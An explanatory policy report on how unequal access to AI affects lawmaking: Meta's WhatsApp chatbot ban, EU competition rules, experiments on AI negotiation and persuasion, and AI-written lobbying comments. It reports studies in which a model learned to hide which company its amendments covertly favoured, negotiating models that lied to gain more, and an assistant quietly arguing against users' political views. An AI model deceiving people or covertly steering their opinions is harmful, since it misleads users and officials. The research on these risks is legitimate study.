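Someone in Madrid who hears about a new rent bill might ask the assistant in WhatsApp what the bill would do. Before January 2026, she could have asked several companies' assistants without leaving the app. After Meta banned rival chatbots, she would have got only Meta AI's answer there, and if it left out the tenants' main objection, she could not have compared it with another assistant's answer in the app. Meta's conflict of interest would be greater if she asked about a bill to regulate Meta, or about a candidate who had promised one.

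Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes control over access to users as one way that market power turns into "private governance". He considers the risk to people's rights greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people can't get those decisions effectively reviewed. WhatsApp arguably meets the first two conditions in much of Europe. It doesn't clearly meet the last, since two authorities reviewed Meta's decision and ordered the company to reverse it. Marciniak's article reviews other research and describes this mechanism but doesn't measure it.

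The evidence that the exclusion affected politics is very weak. No public evidence shows that Meta AI slanted its answers about bills or candidates, or that losing the other assistants changed anyone's opinion or vote. Most people could open ChatGPT in another app within seconds. The main exception would be people whose phone plans give free data only for WhatsApp.

A researcher could have tested this, but no study seems to have done so. From 15 January to 4 March 2026, Meta's ban applied across most of Europe, but in Italy the authority had ordered Meta to suspend it. If Meta complied, Italians kept a choice that Spaniards and Germans lost, for reasons unrelated to politics. A researcher could have started by comparing the answers that people in these countries got about the same EU bill, though seven weeks is probably too short to detect any effect on opinion.

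The Commission's order also does not change Meta AI's built-in place in WhatsApp. Rivals may return as contacts that users have to look for, while Meta's assistant is already there. If most people ask whichever assistant they see first, an assistant's prominence matters more for politics than its availability. Only the older, unfinished part of the Italian case deals directly with prominence.

### Duties to deal and equal terms

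The WhatsApp order imposes a duty to deal, a requirement that a company do business with rivals it would rather refuse. The usual objection is that a company has less reason to build something if it must then share it with competitors. To address this, European law limits the duty, mainly to things that competitors can't do without or that the owner has already opened to outsiders. But this makes it legally safer never to open a platform than to open it and later close it, so a cautious company might keep its next product closed from the start.

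A duty not to discriminate covers the terms of access. The fee shows why a duty to deal isn't enough by itself, because a price that nobody can afford works like a ban. But equal terms are hard to define when the platform has its own assistant, because Meta would only be paying itself if it charged that assistant a fee. The Commission avoided this problem by going back to the terms Meta had chosen before the dispute.

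Enforcement is slow even when it works. Almost eight months passed between Meta's announcement and the Commission's order, and the ban or the fee was in force for nearly five of them. This was fast for the Commission, which had issued temporary orders only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. A full investigation has no deadline. The Italian authority was faster, issuing its order a month after opening its temporary procedure. However, such quick orders rest on provisional findings that a court may overturn.

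These duties would do little for somebody who couldn't get access to a frontier model. A tenants' union that Anthropic turned away would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant, which is hard while OpenAI and Google sell comparable models. The union also doesn't compete with Anthropic, and the WhatsApp theory is about shutting out competitors. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the beginning, for security reasons, so a claimant seeking access to it would face the stricter test for a first refusal.

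### The Digital Markets Act

The EU passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) partly to avoid long cases about abuse. The Commission designates very large platforms, and their owners, known under the Act as "gatekeepers", must then follow a fixed list of duties. The Commission has designated Meta for WhatsApp but didn't use the Act against the chatbot ban. According to Steptoe, this is because none of the duties fit. For example, one duty requires WhatsApp to open up to rival messaging services but doesn't cover AI assistants on the business API.

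The Act fits phones better. It requires Google to let other companies' products work, free of charge, with features that its Android operating system controls. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what this means for 11 features relevant to AI, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. They include voice activation, information about what the user is doing, and the ability to act across apps. Google must give rival assistants access to them on terms comparable with those for Gemini, mostly by 1 August 2027, BTW Media reports. A second decision requires Google to give rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web, anonymised data from its search service.

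Security is a serious objection here, because an assistant that can see what someone is doing and act in other apps could also leak messages or spend money. The Commission's final decision allows for this by requiring certification for access to five features, under a scheme that Google runs. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the scheme for giving Google back some of the discretion that an earlier draft had taken away. An independent certifier could check for the same risks without Google's interest in protecting its own assistant from competitors.

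The Act isn't quick either. The Commission opened the Android proceedings in January 2026, so rivals will have waited 18 months by the main deadline. AI companies now release several generations of models in that time.

The Act's list of covered services does not include generative AI, and the Commission decided in its 2026 review not to add it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's first Digital Markets Act review actually changes*. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that the Act could still apply to a chatbot that counts as a "virtual assistant", which is on the list, or to AI that a designated company builds into a listed service. Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the review a missed opportunity, while ICLE, a law and economics research centre, warns that rules written before a market has settled could discourage innovation.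 The WhatsApp case gives some support to both views, because the drafters of the Act's fixed list of duties did not anticipate a ban on chatbots, but regulators took months to stop the ban under the general law on abuse of dominance.

### Treating AI as infrastructure

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, go much further in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and argue that a few companies dominate important parts of it. They propose remedies drawn from the law on railways, telephone networks and electricity, under which a company in a concentrated layer could have to serve all customers on equal terms or stay out of its customers' lines of business. They also favour publicly funded alternatives.

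Europe's open-internet rules are a more recent model. They bar internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic because of where it comes from. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that today's largest platforms grew because they could reach users without a network owner's permission, and that they now deny newcomers the same chance. It calls for non-discriminatory access to data, computing power and models.

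The analogy fits WhatsApp very well, because it stands between an assistant and its users much as a broadband company does. The analogy is more doubtful for models. Brookings cites research finding that closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, but several competing companies share those totals. The Brookings figure for cloud computing, where three companies control roughly two-thirds of capacity, is better evidence of a bottleneck.

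The objection that regulation discourages investment is also stronger for models. A company might not spend billions on a new model if a regulator could later set the terms of sale. Prices have also been falling without such rules. Supporters can reply that a duty to treat customers equally need not cap prices. Brookings adds that if governments wait until one company has won the market, it will be too late to choose.

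Unlike the WhatsApp order, infrastructure rules could protect customers who don't compete with the provider. A telephone company can't refuse a tenants' union because it dislikes the union's politics, and a strict equal-service rule for AI would probably end OpenAI's ban on lobbying. Such a rule would still need an exception for dangerous skills, so that Anthropic could keep asking why an applicant wants Mythos. If the provider decides when the exception applies, it gets back much of the discretion the rule was supposed to remove, as Google did with its certification scheme.

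## Stronger against weaker AI in bargaining and persuasion

Unequal access to AI matters much less for politics if people with a weaker model do just as well as people with a stronger one. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that contests between people are becoming contests between their AI agents. Researchers have begun to test whether the better agent wins, mostly in price negotiations and conversations about political opinions.

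### A market run by unequal agents

In December 2025 Anthropic let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Each volunteer had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how it should negotiate. An agent with those instructions then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting the volunteer. Afterwards the employees swapped the actual goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

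Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know that some runs mixed models or which run would count. The run that counted used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

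In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with an average price of about $20. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Opus also seemed about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but that difference could be due to chance.

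The employees rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic infers that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the price gap. Each end of the scale meant unfairness to a different side, so complaints in both directions could have cancelled out. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but that is too few people to detect a modest preference. If the inference is right, a lobbying group would be even less likely to notice that it was losing out, because it would never see how the same talks went with another model.

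The sums were small, the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and the company was testing its own products. Unlike a used bike, a clause in a housing bill also has no rough market price. The choice of models is a bigger limitation for questions about access control. Haiku is the cheap option, and customers can pay for a better model, so nobody has to use it because a gatekeeper turned them away. The gap between a company's best model and its smallest is also weak evidence about the gap between the best model and the next best.

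### When the better model doesn't get the better deal

Other experiments found similar gaps, but larger ones for sellers than for buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over cars, electronics and property. Against the same strong buyer, weak sellers took in 7% to 14% less than a strong seller did. Weak buyers overpaid by only 1% to 2%. Some weak models also failed to follow their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded its buyer's budget nearly 12% of the time.

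*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) disputes the general lesson that people draw from Project Deal. The study ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity of a product and the payment for it, and only the buyer knew the likely demand. Stronger models made the deals more valuable overall. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

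But the stronger model did not reliably take the larger share. A model's share was easier to predict from its developer than from its capability. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Capability helped a little among OpenAI's models, where switching from GPT-5.2 to the smaller GPT-5-mini reduced a buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%.

The instructions mattered far more. How patient the prompt told each agent to be accounted for 90% of the differences in shares that the experiment was designed to produce, and anyone can rewrite a prompt. It is less clear which instructions help. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) found that warmth was crucial to success in a large competition between agents, while dominance helped agents get more out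 of the deals they did reach.

Better software around a weak model can also close part of the gap. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on exercises from business-school negotiation courses, with and without added software that tracked the talks and planned each round. The software helped weaker models most. On deals with several issues, it lifted Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 from 12th place to 7th, while the leading models gained little.

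The *PieArena* experiments also set GPT-5 against business students who had just taken a negotiation course. GPT-5 took about 60% of the gains when the only issue was the price of a property. But the students did at least as well when the two sides had to settle several terms of a job offer, which is closer to most political deals than bargaining over a single price.

Models that lied more than their opponents also took a slightly larger share. Lying works better in a one-off exercise than in a legislature, where lobbyists return to the same offices for years and need to be trusted.

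AI negotiators have shown weaknesses that would matter in politics. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood the information but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that models ignored their own leverage, so sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices. Political bargaining depends heavily on leverage, since a senator whose vote decides a bill can demand much more than one whose vote nobody needs. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* were from the GPT-4 era, but newer ones may have improved.

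### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on political persuasion suggest that a model's size matters less than what is done to it after its initial training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from one small enough to run on a phone to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Averaged across its versions, the chatbot shifted their ratings by about 9 points compared with people who had no such conversation.

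A model gets its general abilities in a first, very expensive round of training, and developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training. Among models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, ten times as much computing in the first round made a model about 1.8 points more persuasive. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Based on all the models together, the researchers would expect a hundredfold increase in computing beyond the largest models of the time to add only 3.2 points.

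Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training, in which a second AI model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Prompting the model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

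Models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive, but a larger share of their claims tended to be wrong. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to have been a side effect, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information.

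Model size may matter even less for a single written message, which resembles a letter or briefing more closely than a chat does. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed messages from 24 models to 25,982 people and found that the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

Newer models differ more clearly. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in all. In the second, from November 2025, four models argued against people's views on the minimum wage or on college tuition for immigrants. The figures show how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, with margins of error of several points:

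| Model | Simple instruction to persuade | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive model on average and Grok the least. But GPT-5 matched Claude when each was given its better prompt, and GPT-5 lost almost half its effect with the worse one. A campaign could therefore gain more by testing its prompts than by switching between OpenAI and Anthropic.

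Chen and colleagues attribute much of the models' persuasiveness to recent gains in general ability. In their first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots beat a real campaign advertisement. A few months earlier, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than such advertisements. If general ability explains the change, people who have to wait for each new version lose some persuasive power. But the chatbots also wrote much more, which may explain some of the change. The median was 281 words per conversation in the earlier study and 757 in the latest one.

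There is good evidence that how much an AI can say affects how well it persuades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched frontier models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The experiment didn't compare strong models with weak ones, and a cheap model can also produce text much faster than a person.

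### Why later training narrows the access gap

If persuasiveness came mainly from model size, the few companies that can afford the largest models would control it, and the access gap would probably be as large and lasting as the argument about lawmaking requires. The case for such a gap is weaker if persuasiveness comes mostly from post-training and prompts. A campaign that couldn't get the newest Claude could download an open-weight model, train it to persuade and test its prompts. It might then persuade about as well, even if its model still lagged at coding or mathematics.

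*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) directly compares a frontier model with an open-weight one. In single conversations about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model, moved them by 0.56. The margins of error are wide enough that the real difference could be small, and DeepSeek's effect was large by any usual standard.

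Cheap models may still depend on expensive ones. The model that scored Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on more than 56,000 conversations. A group that OpenAI had shut out would need to build its scorer from something else, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

A company could also use post-training to make an unusually persuasive version of its model and keep it for its own staff or for one customer. Outsiders comparing the public models would not see this advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) add that suppliers could gain influence even if every user had the same model, by deciding which positions the model will argue for. For instance, an AI company could train its model to argue well for every kind of regulation except regulation of AI.

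### Persuasion in ordinary use

Nearly all these results come from people whom researchers paid to discuss politics. To test what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, Velez and colleagues built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For eight weeks in 2026, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of a basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

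This hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions in a comparison group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument, because they rarely talked about anything related to it. Even so, users of the altered assistant rated it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

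The result is reassuring about whether a gatekeeper could influence legislation by having its popular chatbot quietly argue against a bill. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers used a mild instruction and changed only the prompt, while a company could also train the model to persuade.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, among the people researchers contacted again, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months. On a bill that takes two years, an early lead in persuading the public would probably be gone by the final vote, but a lead in the last few weeks could still matter.

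### How much carries over to a legislature

Party leaders bargain when they trade amendments, as do coalition partners when they write a joint programme and two chambers when they settle on a final text. But a legislator usually has to assemble a majority. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes the proposer's task as making concessions to enough people to win, which means working out who will accept the smallest concessions. Most of the experiments with unequal agents had only two sides. Most also gave each side a numerical payoff, but a member of parliament can't easily put a number on a weaker privacy clause.

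In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three. The groups' total gains rose significantly only when they could let the AI negotiate by itself. When it acted as an adviser or coach, people changed or ignored many of its suggestions. Only 19% preferred to hand over the negotiation. Legislators would presumably be at least as reluctant to delegate, so they would lose part of any advantage from a better model.

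Openly sending an AI agent to bargain may itself be a disadvantage. In the group experiment from *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players whom the others believed to be AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human. It made almost no difference whether the label described them as independent agents or as delegates for a person.

Persuasion covers public campaigns, testimony at hearings and appeals to undecided members. The evidence is most relevant to campaigns that ask voters to contact their representatives, because the experiments tested ordinary members of the public. Legislators also hear from the other side, have staff to check claims, and must answer to a party and to voters. Experiments that send AI-written letters to legislators are closer to the real setting. Research, drafting and vote counting, which Hall and Deardorff consider the main work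 of lobbying, are neither bargaining nor persuasion, so these results have little bearing on them.

No published experiment appears to have given two lobbying groups models of different strength and let them compete over the same clause before the same legislators. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates coalition talks between AI agents trained on party positions and compares the outcome with a real coalition agreement, but it is meant to reproduce the talks, not to test who gains from a better model. In the persuasion experiments, each person talked to one persuader and never heard an opponent's reply. Early access lets some groups use a new version of a model while others still use an older one. The experiments give some idea of how much this helps in persuading the public, but not legislators. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one.

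## AI-written lobbying letters, amendments and public comments

Much of what outsiders send to lawmakers and regulators is text, such as letters, draft amendments and comments on proposed rules. A language model can write any of these in seconds. But stronger AI brings more influence over law only if officials act on its text more often than on a weaker model's.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2024

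In a field experiment in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to roughly 7,000 US state legislators. GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, wrote some of the emails and people wrote the others. The reply rate was less than two percentage points higher for the human-written emails. A reply shows only that a legislator's office believed a real constituent had sent the email, since offices may answer constituents regardless of what they think of the request.

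Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, tested a task closer to a lobbyist's daily work. He gave GPT-3.5 the title and summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill might affect the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases, compared with 52.2% for its immediate predecessor. Answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, or about 20 fewer correct answers than GPT-3.5, but would have missed every relevant bill.

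The model then drafted letters to the sponsors of the bills it had picked out. Its first letter for the drug company Alkermes supported a bill that would require Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to negotiate drug prices. A company that sells drugs to Medicare patients would be unlikely to want this. Nay then reminded the model that the company wanted profits and should present its requests as serving some broader purpose. The next letter still supported the bill but asked that negotiators consider research and marketing costs, which is much closer to what a real lobbyist would request.

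Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, studied deceptive lobbying by language models. They built a dataset, LobbyLens, that matches bills with companies the bills might affect. One model wrote amendments that covertly favoured a particular company, and a second model tried to identify the company. The second model often succeeded initially, but the first model became better at hiding the beneficiary once it got feedback. Larger models were better at identifying the beneficiary, so a legislature that can afford one may be better able to detect such amendments.

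These early models could read very little at a time. Nay worked from summaries and had to shorten some of them, while Dogra and colleagues used only short texts. A 2026 frontier model can read a whole bill together with the laws it would amend, and work on the task for days. The Alkermes mistake would be surprising from such a model, so the 2023 scores are of little use for judging what lobbyists can do with AI now.

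### What agencies do with public comments

Regulations offer better evidence than bills, because agencies keep a public record of who asked for what. Under a US procedure called notice and comment, an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from anyone, and must consider them before making the rule final. Courts also expect the agency to respond to significant comments.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments, sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. About 25 million came from a 2017 dispute over internet rules at the Federal Communications Commission, and many of those were copies from mass campaigns. The researchers grouped near-identical comments so that such campaigns would not dominate the data. They then used language models to split each rule into provisions and each comment into claims, and to match the claims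 with the provisions and the agencies' replies.

Agencies borrowed commenters' words fairly often. They directly used wording from 10.8% of the comments on provisions they later rewrote, and paraphrased another 11.8%. For provisions that agencies added after the comment period, the figures were 26% and 32%. Among the comments they answered, agencies agreed with 25%, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%.

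These rates cover only provisions that changed. In the rulemakings where the researchers could compare both versions, agencies rewrote about 12,000 provisions and left about 80,000 as they were, so a comment on a randomly chosen provision is much less likely to change its wording than the rates suggest. But agencies also dropped about 70,000 provisions. Some of those deletions were presumably victories for commenters who had opposed the provisions, and the borrowing rates don't count them.

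Shared wording also doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, since a trade association may have suggested the same phrase to officials in a meeting. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of the cases that the software had labelled as direct borrowing. Despite these caveats, a well-targeted comment has a reasonable chance of ending up in federal law.

Spangher and colleagues also tested whether AI can write comments like the ones people send. They gave five models the proposals from 558 rulemakings and asked how each rule should change. Another model compared the answers with what people had written. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim by any human commenter. The models commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on a few. The models also rarely objected outright. About 5% of GPT-5 mini's claims opposed a proposal, compared with 30% of human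 claims. Procedure was the subject of 60% of its claims, compared with 16% of human claims. The AI-written comments contained almost no arguments from personal experience.

The models were much better at sounding like commenters, matching human styles of writing and argument 65% to 82% of the time. An official skimming the comments might therefore not notice how little of their substance came from people affected by the rule.

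GPT-5 had the lowest match rate, at 18.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, had the highest, at 30.3%. This doesn't mean Llama is better at lobbying, because a claim that no human thought of may be excellent. GPT-5 was also run at a low reasoning setting, and no newer model was tested. Still, these results don't support the idea that stronger models bring more influence over regulation. GPT-5's match rate rose to 24.7% when it could consult evidence from other public comments. A union with good records of workplace injuries may therefore gain more from giving them to an ordinary model than from getting a better one.

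### Whose side the models take

Sometimes a model and a human commenter made a point about the same thing. Spangher and colleagues then checked whether the two took the same side, and sorted the results by the kind of organisation the person spoke for:

| Whose comments | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
| GPT-5 mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
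| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |
| Human commenters | Individuals (86%) | Advocacy groups (71%) |

Unions came last for four of the five models. Telling a model to write as a union changed its tone and stance but not its arguments, and the GPT models' agreement with real unions moved by only a few points. In the test rulemakings, about three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

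Part of this may reflect how unpopular the unions' positions are. The paper states that other people also agreed with unions least, although its table puts advocacy groups last among human commenters. The slant also looks weaker in the strongest model, GPT-5. Its agreement with its most and least favoured groups differed by seven points, less than the difference among human commenters. The researchers suspect that the formal language of a proposed rule leads a model to write like lawyers and officials, as industry and government commenters do, but they did not test this.

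A slant of this kind is a form of influence that doesn't depend on who has access. Suppose a housing agency proposes a rule on repairs, and a tenants' union and a landlords' association both ask the same free model to draft a comment. Both drafts might request clearer definitions and a longer deadline. The landlords lose little, because their main arguments were about cost and procedure anyway, but the tenants' draft might never mention mould. Wider access would lead more people to submit drafts with the same gap.

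The tenants can correct the draft if they notice what is missing, so the effect is probably greatest for people who rely on the model because they don't know the subject. The same effect could occur again when agencies review the comments. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, and if a summary kept returning to procedure, officials would be reading what "the median lawyer would have said", as Spangher and colleagues put it. Former federal officials also warn that courts may overturn agency actions in which AI played a part, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

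A model can be slanted without anyone intending it, but a supplier could also choose which positions its model will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues warned. Either kind of slant could exist even if everybody can buy the best model.

### The campaign against southern California's air rules

On 6 June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have imposed fees on new gas appliances and set sales targets for electric ones. The district's staff had worked on them for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with fewer than ten for most items on the board's agenda.

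The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a utility that publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not tell reporters who had paid for the campaign or what it cost. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which republished a Los Angeles Times investigation, made the case widely known, but its headline overstates the evidence that AI wrote the comments and that they swayed the decision.

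It isn't certain that AI generated the comments. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirmed that the company offers AI for personalising messages but denied using it in this campaign. A Sierra Club campaigner who had supported the rules doubted the denial and called for an investigation.

The grounds for suspecting that some of the emails were fake are stronger. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 emails was fake, and the district drew no conclusion.

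The effect on the vote is just as hard to establish. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was advertising his own success. People inside the agency also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) reports that many board members mentioned worried citizens when explaining their votes, and that one who voted no said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

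But the board was under a lot of other pressure. Almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, according to Klink. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for one side or the other. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so the emails could have been decisive, but so could several of the other pressures.

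Whatever CiviClick used to write the emails, a model from 2023 could have written them, so the campaign did not depend on a frontier model. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database, which would mean that about one in 25 sent a message. The database and the money to use it were harder to get than such a model.

A second, much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area opposed limits on gas water heaters. At least 85 letters came from a software company that uses AI, and the people named on them had not written or sent them, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the software company. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter that the council was campaigning against the limits, but neither organisation explained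 what the money was for.

Staff recommended a one-year delay in spring 2026, and the council claimed victory. On 4 November the board kept the rule but moved its start to January 2028 and exempted low-income owners and homes where installation would be difficult. Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026) attributes the changes to the board's earlier questions about costs. If the letters contributed, they helped bring about a delay and some exemptions that many genuine residents probably wanted too.

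### How governments have responded

California's legislature responded by passing SB 1159. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists no votes against it in either house's final roll call. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system doesn't count as a "person" or a "member of the public" when it comments on a rule or asks for records. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they send about as many as a person ordinarily would.

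That exception came late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing, proposed adding it explicitly because AI can help people who would otherwise struggle to take part, including people with disabilities. Cities and counties supported the bill. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed it at that stage because they thought it made participation harder without doing much to prevent fraud.

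They had a point about fraud. The bill's author justified it by citing the 20,000 southern California emails, which he described as AI-generated. If Clevinger's denial is true, the new ban on impersonation would not have covered the emails, because it applies only to impersonation done with AI. A campaign that invents supporters with an ordinary mail-merge program would be illegal only under some other law.

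Agencies can also make comments harder to send. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reported that the Irish office that hears appeals over environmental information stopped taking them by email in 2026, after it received long AI-written submissions full of errors and irrelevant references. The office's web form has a word limit. One official pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the form, and others worried about applicants who aren't good with computers. These were appeals, not lobbying, but a legislature or regulator that gets too much machine-written text will face the same choice about whether to make submissions harder. A new form might make people who write only occasionally give up, though professional lobbyists will cope with it.

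### Lobbyists and their budgets

Lobbyists were cautious about AI at first. In September 2023, Ackley's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* reported that several lobbyists used it for research, first drafts and notes on hearings. One said his firm still had a person read every bill because "we don't really trust it yet". Another said he would resist letting AI write legislative text, but he hoped faster analysis would help small firms like his compete with large ones. Nearly all expected personal relationships to matter as much as before.

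How lobbyists use AI in 2026 is less well documented, but vendors are selling it to them. Campaigns & Elections' *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs* (2026), a sponsored article, promotes software for the weekly reports that firms send to their clients. These reports have grown longer as clients ask firms to follow more subjects. Because the article is an advertisement, it doesn't show what most firms do. But using a slightly better model for this kind of office work would make little difference to the law.

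Organizations are also hiring many more people to lobby, especially on AI. *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many had several clients, so the report also counted lobbyist-client pairings, 82% of which involved companies or their trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

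Public Citizen, which wants stricter AI regulation, counted anyone who reported lobbying on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres even once. Many of the clients were hospitals, banks or manufacturers, not AI companies. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and their fourth-quarter earnings were 38% higher than a year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026).

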